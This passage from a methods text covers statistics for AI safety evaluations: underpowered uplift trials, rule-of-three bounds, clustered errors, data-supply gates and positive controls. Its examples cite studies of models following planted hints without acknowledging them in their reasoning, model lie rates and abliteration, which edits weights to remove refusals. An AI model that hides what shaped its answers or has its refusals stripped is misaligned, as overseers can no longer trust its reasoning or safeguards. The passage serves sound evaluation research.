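Hong and colleagues report slightly higher power for the last two rows, 73% and 36%. On either calculation, a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the odds. It would have needed about 880 people, nearly six times as many as took part, to have 90% power to detect that effect. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its senior authors on the website of the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026).

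Because there were so few successes, the team replaced its planned test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. With five successes in the group without AI, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance. If AI had truly doubled the odds of success, the AI group would have had only nine or ten on average.

### What the trial can and cannot rule out

The confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from a 9.9-point fall to a 6.9-point rise. It excludes both the 21.6-point rise in the team's plan and the 15-point rise that the experts and forecasters predicted. The risk ratio, the completion rate with AI divided by the rate without it, is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes 2.15, the ratio of the planned rates. The data therefore exclude the planned effect as a difference but not as a ratio, because the completion rate without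 AI was only about a third of what the team had assumed.

Whether the difference or the ratio matters more depends on the decision. The difference better measures how many extra novices would succeed under the trial's conditions. The ratio may be more useful for predicting results if novices had more than eight weeks, since more of them would then succeed without AI, though nobody knows whether the ratio would stay the same.

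To get more information from the same participants, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five of the trial's tasks, which lets results on one task inform the estimates for the others. The model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold.) For a typical new task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that AI helps at all was about 86%.

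The pooled estimate points in the opposite direction from the main result, but the main result rests on only nine successes, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could shift it. The pooled model uses more data, including tasks that about half the participants completed, where a difference is easier to detect. However, the team chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it depends on the assumption that AI's effects on different tasks are related.

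| Claim about mid-2025 models | What the trial's data support |
|---|---|
| AI raised completion of the core tasks by 15 points or more | The data exclude this. |
| AI at least tripled the completion rate | The data exclude this. |
| AI doubled the completion rate | The result is inconclusive. |
| AI had no effect on completion | The result is inconclusive. |
| AI helped people get further through individual tasks | Exploratory analyses suggest that it did. |

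The paper's abstract says that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, which is a fair summary if "substantially" means 15 points, but not if it means a doubling. The METR post calls the result very informative, partly because it surprised experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, while the paper says that low completion rates "limit informativeness". These judgments are compatible, because the trial was informative about the large increase that many experts expected and inconclusive about smaller ones. The trial also provides little evidence about later systems. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

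### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims there is no important difference, whereas an ordinary significance test puts it on anyone who claims there is a difference. Researchers choose a margin, which should be the smallest effect of interest, and take as their null hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject an effect at or above the upper margin and one to reject an effect at or below the lower margin. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researchers may claim that the effect is smaller than the margin. The 90% interval check described earlier gives the same answer.

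A 90% interval for the difference in the Active Site trial runs from about −8.3 to +5.4 points. The trial therefore passes an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points but fails one with a margin of 5. The team did not register either margin, so these tests are only illustrative. Someone worried only about an increase needs just the upper test, which excludes any rise of more than 5.4 points.

A team can also plan for an informative null by putting the baseline rate into both variance terms of the sample-size formula and using the margin as the difference. If 6.6% of novices succeed with or without AI, a trial needs about 420 people per group for a 90% chance of excluding a 5-point rise. Excluding a 5-point change in either direction takes about 530 per group, because both tests have to succeed. A safety team that expects to find no effect should do this calculation as well as the usual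 one, since a study with good power to detect a large effect may still be too imprecise to exclude a smaller one that matters.

### Power calculated after the results

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate "observed power", the power their study would have if the true effect equalled the observed one. If it is high, they take the null result as good evidence of no effect. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) lists 19 journals that had published articles recommending power calculations after an experiment, and explains why observed power cannot support that inference.

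For a one-sided test, observed power is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*ₐ − *z*ₒ, where *z*ₐ is the critical value and *z*ₒ is the observed difference in standard errors. The p-value depends only on *z*ₒ, so observed power can be calculated from the p-value and the significance level alone. At a significance level of 0.05, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has an observed power of 50%, and a less significant result always has less, so a non-significant result cannot have high observed power. Active Site's p-value was 0.759 because the AI group did slightly worse, and the corresponding observed power of about 1% adds no further information.

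Active Site's 36% comes from a different calculation. Hong and colleagues took the completion rate without AI from their data, but they chose an odds ratio of 2 as the effect to detect, while the observed odds ratio was about 0.8, so the result does not depend on the p-value. It shows that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, and it helps in choosing the size of the next trial. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites earlier work warning against extending the criticism of observed power to every power analysis done after data collection.

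Hoenig and Heisey do criticise one use of this second kind of calculation, which is treating high power at a chosen effect as evidence that the true effect is smaller. In their example, a study estimates a mean of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255. The result just misses significance, and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The study had 97% power to detect a mean of 4, so by the power argument a mean of 4 is unlikely. But 4 lies inside the interval, so the data do not refute it.

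The same reasoning applies to the likelihood ratio of 1.5 for a null result at 36% power. Active Site's interval is more informative because it shows that the data are strong evidence against a 15-point rise but almost no evidence against a small one.

### Zero events and the rule of three

Many safety tests look for behaviour that should never occur and do not find it. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is approximately 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

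Three hundred trials with no misbehavior bound the misbehavior rate below about 1%, and 3,000 bound it below about 0.1%. A run with no misbehavior on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, could bound it below 0.6%. Even rates this low can matter, because a model that misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations will do so about 1,000 times in a million.

A model that meets the target can easily fail the test. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a harmful response. One harmful response raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a team that wants to tolerate one needs about 4,700 trials to meet the same limit. Missed detections also raise the bound. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful responses, the bound on the true rate is 3/(0.8*n*), and a team needs 3,750 clean trials to get below 0.1%.

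Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. A clean run on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that a model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but it multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds in favour of half the rate.

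Comparing two versions of a model takes even more data. Evaluators need 3,679 prompts per version to have 80% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur found that the power of eight safety test suites for this comparison ranged from 15% to 59%. Most of them would probably miss a real halving of the harm rate and, for the same reason, a doubling.

Kaur's calculations also suggest using attacks as an alternative to ever larger test sets. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a model raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. The same increase would take roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. These success rates are hypothetical, and to measure them for a real attack, researchers need models they already know to be safe or unsafe.

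### Why the apparent sample can be too large

The calculations so far assume independent observations. A machine learning study can have thousands of responses but far fewer independent observations. Treating the responses as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow and null results look stronger than they are. Messing found standard errors that were 40 to 60% too small. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, a study with standard errors this far off has only 16 to 36% as much information as it appears to have.

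**Clustered questions.** Questions about the same passage, or paraphrases of one question, tend to get similar answers. If each cluster contains *m* questions and the correlation between answers in a cluster is *r*, the effective sample size is the number of questions divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* tests whether models seek resources they do not need, using 30 questions in six paraphrases each, or 180 prompts. Those prompts would be equivalent to about 51 independent ones if the correlation were 0.5, and to 30 if it were perfect. If a model gave no bad answers, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate of bad answers at 1.7% for 180 independent prompts but at about 10% for 30. The study avoids treating paraphrases as independent by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

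Researchers can also correct the standard error directly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula from Miller's 2024 work on error bars:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same cluster, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. If answers within a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the answers are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

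Asking a model the same question many times reduces the randomness in its answers to that question but provides no information about other questions. Suppose a model passes half of its trials, with a variance of 0.15 between questions and 0.10 between repeated answers. One answer to each of 100 questions gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. Ten answers to each question reduce it to 4 points, and unlimited answers would reduce it only to 3.9. If researchers treated the 1,000 answers as independent, they would wrongly report 1.6 points. Chandrahas provides clustered standard errors in the *evalci* software to prevent this mistake.

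A study that uses too few training seeds can find a convincing difference that isn't real. A random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data in a training run, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce models that behave differently. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning algorithm ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and got average learning curves that looked like those of two different algorithms.

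When researchers want to know whether a training method works in general, their sample size is the number of training runs. Suppose lie rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. With three runs per condition, the 95% interval for the difference between conditions is about plus or minus 9 points, however many conversations the team scores. With ten runs, it is about plus or minus 4. A single run per condition gives no estimate of this variation. The interval for the honesty-training result, −10 to +7, came from resampling conversations, so it does not account for variation between training runs.

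Researchers can sometimes gain precision without collecting more data. If two models answer the same questions, their scores usually rise and fall together, and the variance of the difference is Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*). With equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, this is 40% of the variance obtained by treating the two sets of answers as unrelated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons generally because they increase power "for free". Knowing where the noise comes from also helps. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

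### Current guidance on error bars

In 2020, Card and colleagues found that standard test sets in language processing were too small to detect many of the differences that papers reported as significant. NIST has since drafted a guide to benchmark evaluations that recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. In a February 2026 NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues warn that some common ways of computing benchmark scores produce invalid uncertainty estimates. They propose regression models that estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in the scores.

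*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* notes that a simple version of such a model assumes the same correlation within every cluster. If some passages have nearly identical questions and others do not, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, but the model only approximates it. Comparing the two estimates is a useful check.

An error bar shows how precise a study was, but readers of a null result also need to know how large an effect the study could have detected. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators explain how they chose their sample size and number of runs, what effects they could detect, and how they checked assumptions such as independence.

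Answering these questions early can show that an experiment is not worth running. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of whether models improve by training on their own output, counts the problems whose outcome changes between evaluations. The researchers considered adding another model, gpt-oss-20b, with 300 to 400 problems. They calculated that each condition would yield 60 to 90 such changes, but their analysis needed 249. They left the model out because a null result from it "would be uninformative and a difference from it unreliable".

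## Minimum data-supply gates

Researchers seldom get to analyse every observation they planned. Models refuse some requests and answer others in a form the software can't read, and filters remove duplicates and unsuitable items. Many safety metrics also apply only where a particular behaviour occurred. For example, a team can't measure how often a model admits to its lies unless the model lies.

A data-supply gate is a minimum number of usable observations, fixed in advance. If fewer reach the analysis, the team does not interpret the main comparison and reports an inconclusive result. *Phantom Gains* in effect applied such a gate in advance when it left out gpt-oss-20b.

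### Counting usable cases

The usable count is the planned number of observations multiplied by the share that survives each stage:

usable count = *N* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

Each rate *r* is the share of observations that pass one stage, among those that passed all the earlier ones.

In experiments with hints, the product shrinks quickly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers hope to monitor that reasoning for signs of trouble. This only works if the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. To test it, researchers add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If the model ignores the hint, they exclude the case because there is no influence to reveal. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method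 meant to make reasoning more faithful, also requires that the model answered correctly without the hint.

Suppose a team runs 1,000 prompts under that stricter rule. The model gives a readable answer to 95% of them, gets 84% of those right without the hint, and switches from 5% of those correct answers to the hinted one. That leaves 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.84 × 0.05, or about 40 cases, a yield of 4%. If the model admits to using the hint in half of them, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 15 percentage points. A 10-point margin requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96 cases, which at a 4% yield means about 2,400 prompts.

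The rates must be conditional because the stages are often related. A model probably follows hints more readily when it is unsure of the answer. Multiplying its overall accuracy by its overall hint-following rate would then overestimate the supply.

Yields vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, for 5,976 runs per kind of hint. Young counted every switch to the hinted answer, whether or not the original answer was correct.

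| Hint | Usable cases | Share of runs | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 54% | 79% |
| Answer the automated grader expects | 2,829 | 47% | 78% |
| Expert's opinion | 2,034 | 34% | 54% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 26% | 70% |
| Model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 11% | 36% |
| Hinted answer always listed first | 186 | 3% | Not compared |

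Young left the last hint out of the comparison, partly because it produced so few cases and partly because it adds no text for a keyword search to find. The supposed earlier answer yielded an average of 54 cases per model, so a typical model's rate for that hint has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the researchers could not compute one of the measures for one combination of model, dataset and hint because it had no qualifying cases.

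Some cases pass the filter by chance. If a model changes its answer at random on 3% of four-option questions, about a third of those changes will land on the hinted option. These make up 1% of all prompts, or a quarter of the cases that pass if the yield is 4%. The hint did not influence these answers, so the model has nothing to acknowledge, and counting them makes it look less candid than it is. *CRoS* used open-ended questions to make chance matches rarer.

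A measurement can be inaccurate even with many usable cases. Young had 10,276 usable cases for the five hints in the comparison, enough for a margin of error below one percentage point if the cases were independent. But the measured acknowledgement rate was 70% under one method of classifying the reasoning and 83% under another.

### A gate for each condition

A gate on the total count can hide a shortage in one condition. Suppose researchers train a model to ignore hints and want to know whether the training also changed how often it admits to following them. With 2,400 prompts per condition, the untrained model follows the hint in 96 cases (4%) and the trained model in 24 (1%). The total of 120 would pass a gate of 100, yet the margin of error on the difference in admission rates is about 22 points. Even unlimited data from the untrained model would only reduce it to 20 points. The gate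 should therefore apply to each condition separately. A 10-point margin on the difference requires about 192 cases per condition.

When a treatment changes which cases qualify, the conditions become harder to compare. The 24 questions on which the trained model still follows the hint may be unusually hard, and the model might be more or less likely to acknowledge hints on hard questions for reasons unrelated to the training. Collecting more data does not remove this problem. One remedy is to measure something defined for every prompt, such as how often the model follows a hint without acknowledging it. If both models acknowledge half of the hints they follow, this rate is 2% of all prompts before training and 0.5% afterwards. With 2,400 prompts per condition, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. However, this measure does not show how often the model acknowledges a hint when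 it follows one.

### Estimating the yield in a pilot

A pilot run can show whether the gate can be met, but a small pilot gives only a rough answer. Eight usable cases from 200 prompts suggest a yield of 4%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 7.7%. The team would then need between about 1,250 and 4,700 prompts to get 96 cases. If 200 prompts produce no usable cases, the yield is probably below about 1.5%, by the rule of three, and the team would need at least 6,400 prompts.

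Even if a team knows the yield is exactly 4%, 2,400 prompts will produce fewer than 96 cases almost half the time. The team would need about 2,850 prompts for a 95% chance of reaching the gate.

Yields can also change after the pilot. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run trials of how much AI helps people. One expert described a model that began refusing far more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The studies the experts discussed had a median sample of 110 people, so these trials have little data to spare. Researchers studying misuse cannot recruit malicious actors, the people of most interest, so they study students or professionals instead.

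### Recruitment gates in clinical trials

Clinical trials often recruit fewer patients than planned. *Progression criteria in trials with an internal pilot* (Herbert, Julious and Goodacre, 2019) cites an audit of publicly funded British trials in which only 85 of 151 (56%) reached their target sample size. Many trials now begin with an internal pilot, an opening phase after which the organisers compare progress with targets they set in advance. Data from this phase count towards the final analysis, unlike data from a separate pilot study. Of the 134 trials that Herbert and colleagues reviewed, 97 planned an internal pilot. A typical trial aimed to recruit a fifth of its patients in the first third of its recruitment period, which allows for hospitals that are slow to start.

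The targets are called progression criteria, and many follow a traffic-light scheme: continue, make changes or stop. The protocol for *Youth Culturally adapted Manual Assisted Problem Solving Training (YCMAP)*, a trial for Pakistani adolescents who have harmed themselves, sets a pilot target of 200 participants. The trial continues if it has at least 180, the team starts a rescue plan if it has between 120 and 180, and the trial stops if it has fewer than 120. A trial of steroids for sudden hearing loss sets separate thresholds for three stages at which it could lose data. According to its *Protocol for a multicentre randomised controlled trial of STeroid Administration Routes*, it continues unchanged only if recruitment is on target, at least 90% of patients follow their assigned treatment and fewer than 5% drop out.

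A lenient threshold can let an underpowered study proceed. Herbert and colleagues criticise one trial that would continue without major changes at 75% of its recruitment target. If a trial planned for 90% power recruits only 75% of its target, its power falls to about 80%. If it recruits half, its power falls to about 63%.

*Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* (Avery, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) recommends setting targets as patients per hospital per month, because a total can fall short simply when contracts delay the opening of some hospitals. In its example, the organisers of By-Band-Sleeve, a trial of obesity surgery, used the same multiplication as the hint experiment. They expected 60% of referred patients to be eligible and, at first, 30% of those to agree to take part, or 18% of referrals. In the pilot, 74% were eligible but fewer agreed than expected. The revised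 plan assumed 60% and 20% for the first 18 months, or 12% of referrals, so recruiting each patient would require 1.5 times as many referrals. Avery and colleagues also warn that pilots in enthusiastic hospitals can overestimate recruitment elsewhere. Pilots on hand-picked prompts can similarly overestimate how much usable data other prompts will supply.

Blinded sample-size re-estimation addresses a different shortage, in which the participants arrive but the data are noisier or the events rarer than planned. Partway through the trial, statisticians pool the outcomes from both groups, without knowing who received which treatment, and recalculate the sample size. If they planned for a standard deviation of 10 and find 12, the required sample grows by 44%, since it is proportional to the variance. The pooled data do not show which group is doing better, so the adjustment has very little effect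 on the false-positive rate. In the Active Site trial, a pooled count would have shown that about 6% of participants were completing the core tasks, compared with the planned 30% or so.

For an AI evaluation, the budget can set the thresholds. If a team can afford 5,000 prompts per condition and needs 96 usable cases in each, at least 1.9% of prompts must yield a usable case. The team might continue if a pilot yields 4% or more, stop if it yields less than 1.9%, and otherwise look for losses it can repair, such as answers the software fails to read. A pilot of 200 prompts is too small for this purpose, but a 4% yield in a pilot of 1,000 would give an estimated range of about 3% to 5.4%.

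### Floors and ceilings

A study can collect all its planned data and still have almost nothing to analyse. This happens when the measured rate is already too close to zero to fall by a meaningful amount (a floor effect) or too close to the maximum to rise by one (a ceiling effect).

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two models, Gemma and Qwen, with their abliterated versions, whose weights had been edited to stop them refusing requests. Each of the four models made 5,400 predictions about whether a Polish stock would rise or fall, and output a confidence score from 0 to 1 with each prediction. Fafuła had preregistered the hypothesis that the original models would give low scores, 0.45 or less, more often than the abliterated ones. But at most 0.2% of any model's predictions, or about 11 of 5,400, had scores that low, so abliteration could not have reduced the share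 by more than 0.2 percentage points.

Neither version of Gemma made any predictions with such low confidence. Qwen's share fell by 0.15 points (interval 0.06 to 0.24), which was statistically significant but too small to matter. Fafuła reported the hypothesis as not confirmed, then tried a cut-off of 0.60 and labelled that analysis exploratory because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the data. With the new cut-off, Gemma's low-confidence share rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of the prediction. A gate on the original models' low-confidence share would have exposed the problem early, because a share can't fall by *d* points from a baseline below *d*.

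The models also chose how far ahead to predict, and both versions of Gemma picked the shortest period, one week, at least 99.6% of the time. Fafuła writes that they had no room to move, but Gemma's share of one-week predictions could still have fallen a long way, although it could hardly have risen. Abliteration cut Qwen's share from about 95% to 55%. Gemma's showed no such drop, so the result is evidence that abliteration did not greatly reduce its preference for one-week predictions.

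A small experiment on short prefixes had a more complete ceiling effect. A language model wrote the first one or two tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer, and the experimenter computed a score from the model's probabilities for the next token to test whether it predicts how often the finished answer is correct. The eight tasks were mostly simple sums and one-word factual questions, with 64 openings in total and 12 completions of each. All 768 completions were correct, so there was no variation in accuracy to predict. For 17 + 28, the opening "45" was already the full answer.

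A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. When every success rate is 100%, the standard deviation of the success rates is zero, and so is their covariance with the other quantity. The correlation is then zero divided by zero, which the software reported as undefined.

The experimenter called this a "useful null result". It was useful because it showed that the tasks were too easy and that the next test needed harder ones, but it was not a null result about the hypothesis. A null result requires an estimate, and this experiment produced neither an estimate nor an interval, so it excludes no correlation, however strong. It belongs in the decision table's row for too little usable data. The experimenter largely agreed, concluding that the experiment neither supports nor refutes the idea. The risk of mistaking such an experiment for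 a null result is greater when software replaces undefined values with zeros, since eight tasks with a correlation of zero would look like a consistent finding.

A suitable gate for this experiment would check that results vary across tasks, as well as checking the number of completions. If one of the 768 answers had been wrong, a correlation could have been computed, but it would have depended entirely on that one completion. The experimenter could have required, for example, at least five tasks with success rates between 10% and 90%. A few completions per task would have shown that no task fell in that range.

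### Enough data from the wrong cases

Counting the remaining cases does not reveal whether they resemble the missing ones. In 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on their tasks, with an interval from 2% to 39%. It began a follow-up that August with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) explains that the follow-up results are an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps.

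Developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The study therefore lost tasks on which developers expected AI to help most.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these estimates probably understate the true speed-up because developers held back tasks on which AI would have saved more time. Without that context, the new recruits' result could be mistaken for a fairly precise finding of little or no effect. If developers held back one task in five, AI would have halved the time on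 those, and all tasks were about the same length, a 4% saving on the submitted tasks would correspond to 13% overall.

A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports that direction of bias. It estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The original study may have had a milder form of the problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

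Gates on each condition would have caught only part of this data loss. The counts would have shown that some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the condition without AI, and that one finished none of them. But the counts would not have included tasks that developers never submitted, and METR could estimate that loss only by asking the developers.

The numbers were sometimes cited without their caveats. By April, posts were citing the follow-up as evidence of an 18% productivity boost, a reading that the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects.

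METR has considered several new designs. Assigning each developer to work only with or only without AI would stop them from choosing tasks based on whether they could use it, but more developers might refuse to join, and the study would have less statistical power. Another option is to give everyone the same task, so that participants can't choose. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design, in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot avoids the earlier selection problem by measuring something narrower, how much more a newer model helps than an older one.

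### Collecting more data or stopping

When a study doesn't meet a data-supply gate, the researchers can collect more data or give up on the comparison. Han (2026) gave up on it in *Nothing Breaks*, a study of tools that check whether a server's settings protect its traffic against future quantum computers. Han planned to measure how often these tools raise false alarms on harmless changes by replaying real changes from seven production sources. Han had preregistered a rule against reporting any rate or ranking with fewer than 100 usable changes. A search of 3,145 commits (recorded changes to code) produced only 30 unique test cases, a yield of just under 1%, so Han reported no false-alarm rate.

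Thirty cases would have supported only a weak claim. Even if a tool had raised no false alarms on them, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would have been about 10%, compared with 3% for 100 cases. Han kept one finding from the search, that the files of a widely used configuration tool do not show which encryption a given server will receive. This finding needed no minimum sample because one example is enough to show that such tools exist.

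Han refused to keep widening the search until it reached the required minimum of data, calling that the failure preregistration exists to prevent. Researchers who keep adding data until they are allowed to report a result may bias it, depending on what determines when they stop.

If a team stops collecting as soon as it has 96 usable cases, without looking at how many contain an admission, the estimated admission rate is unbiased because each new case is as likely to contain an admission as the last. At Han's yield, about 10,500 commits from the same sources, filtered in the same way, would have given 100 cases without biasing the false-alarm rate.

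Topping up does cause bias in several situations:

- **The team looks at the effect first.** If it collects more data only when the difference is not yet significant, it gives chance a second opportunity to produce a false positive.
- **The new data come from somewhere else.** Suppose a team has 40 cases from hints about the model's earlier answer and adds 56 from hints about a stolen answer key, which are much easier to collect. At Young's average rates, the share of cases with an acknowledgement would rise from 36% to 61%, though no model had become more candid.
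- **The team loosens its definition of "usable".** Accepting answers that it had previously rejected can favour one condition, especially if the people deciding can see the outcomes.
- **Only one condition gets new data.** If the provider has updated the model in the meantime, the comparison mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of the update.
- **The count is itself the outcome.** A team that stops at the tenth lie and divides ten by the number of conversations will overestimate a low lie rate by about 11% on average, because the last conversation always contains a lie. Dividing nine by the number of conversations minus one removes the bias.

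Han's refusal was therefore stricter than the statistics required for data from the same sources, but new kinds of sources could well have changed the answer. A strict rule is also easier for outsiders to check, since they cannot see whether a team looked at the results before extending its search. Teams can keep both advantages by registering the extension along with the gate. In the hint experiment, the team might plan to run prompts from one fixed pool in random order, alternating between conditions, until each condition has 96 usable cases or the team has used its 5,000 prompts per condition. If the prompts run out first, the team would report the comparison as inconclusive and publish the raw counts so that others could combine them with their own.

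## Positive controls and manipulation checks

A home test for a virus usually has two lines. The test line appears if the sample contains the virus. The control line appears if liquid has travelled along the strip and the chemicals that produce the colour still work. If the control line is missing, the test is invalid, so a blank test line is no evidence that the virus is absent, and the user has to take another test.

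The control line on a rapid virus test is a positive control, a condition in which the effect should appear whenever the study is working. It checks only the steps it shares with the real measurement. The line still appears if someone barely touches the swab to their nose, because it doesn't depend on how much virus reached the strip. A language-model experiment has a similar fault when the treatment never reaches the model, for example because the software dropped a prompt. Researchers look for this fault with a manipulation check, a test of whether the intended change took place.

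### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, explains how to judge a trial's assay sensitivity, which is its ability to tell effective treatments from ineffective ones. Finding that one treatment beats another demonstrates assay sensitivity, but finding no difference does not, because either the new drug doesn't work or the trial could not have shown that it does.

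The guideline lists faults that shrink the measured difference between an effective drug and a useless one. Patients may skip their pills, take other medicines, recover without help or not have the disease. Even in well-run trials, effective drugs for anxiety and seasonal allergies, like antidepressants, often fail to beat a placebo.

A three-arm trial tests for this directly by comparing the new drug with a placebo and a drug that doctors know is effective.

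| New drug against placebo | Known drug against placebo | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The new drug works. |
| No detected difference | Better | The trial could detect a working drug, so the null counts against the new one. The confidence interval shows which effects it excludes. |
| No detected difference | No detected difference | The trial has not shown that it could detect a working drug, so it cannot show that the new one fails. |
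| Better | No detected difference | The new drug works, and its success shows that the trial could detect an effect. The known drug's dose may have been too low, or it may have missed significance by chance. |

When a trial has no placebo group, researchers have to infer its assay sensitivity from evidence that similar past trials regularly detected the known drug's effect and that the new trial was run in the same way.

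The guideline gives advice on trials that aim to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect, and this advice applies closely to AI safety evaluations. If the drug and placebo groups have similar rates of the side effect, the researchers need to know that they would have seen a difference had the drug caused it. The guideline therefore says that such a trial should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the side effect.

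### The St John's wort trial

*Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's Wort) in Major Depressive Disorder* (Hypericum Depression Trial Study Group, 2002) reports a trial of a popular herbal remedy. For eight weeks, 340 patients at 12 American clinics took St John's wort, a placebo, or the standard antidepressant sertraline. The researchers included sertraline to evaluate the study's sensitivity. The two main outcomes were the fall in a depression score and the share of patients with a full response, meaning they had few remaining symptoms and a clinician judged them much improved.

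| | Placebo | St John's wort | Sertraline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score | 9.20 | 8.68 | 10.53 |
| p-value against placebo | – | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Full response | 31.9% | 23.9% | 24.8% |
| p-value against placebo | – | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Neither treatment beat the placebo on either outcome. Without the sertraline group, the trial would look like an informative null. The team had planned it to detect a rise in full response from 35% to 55%. Calculated from the raw percentages, the 95% interval for St John's wort runs from a 20-point fall to a 4-point rise, well below the planned 20-point rise. But the interval for sertraline runs from a 19-point fall to a 5-point rise, so by the same reasoning the trial would show that an established antidepressant barely helps anyone reach a full response. A narrow interval doesn't rule out the possibility that something about the trial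 hid the benefits of both treatments.

Only 36% of the sertraline group reached the highest permitted dose, compared with 54% of each of the other groups. The researchers thought this might partly explain sertraline's weak showing, according to Huffman in *Tips from Other Journals*, a summary for family doctors.

Chance could also explain why sertraline did not significantly outperform placebo. The standard error of the difference between them was about 0.98 points on the depression score, so the trial had 80% power only if sertraline's true advantage was at least 2.75 points. If the true advantage was 2 points, even a flawless trial would have missed significance almost half the time. A positive control needs its own power calculation, or its failure will be hard to interpret.

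The trial had some sensitivity, since sertraline beat the placebo on clinicians' ratings of improvement, a secondary outcome (p = 0.02). The researchers conceded that low assay sensitivity might explain their result, but thought the "complete absence of trends suggestive of efficacy" for St John's wort was noteworthy. That argument is somewhat persuasive for the depression score, on which sertraline did somewhat better than the placebo and the herb slightly worse, but not for full response, on which both treatments did worse than the placebo.

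### Controls for language-model experiments

Machine learning researchers can build several kinds of check into an experiment, and each covers a different part of the pipeline.

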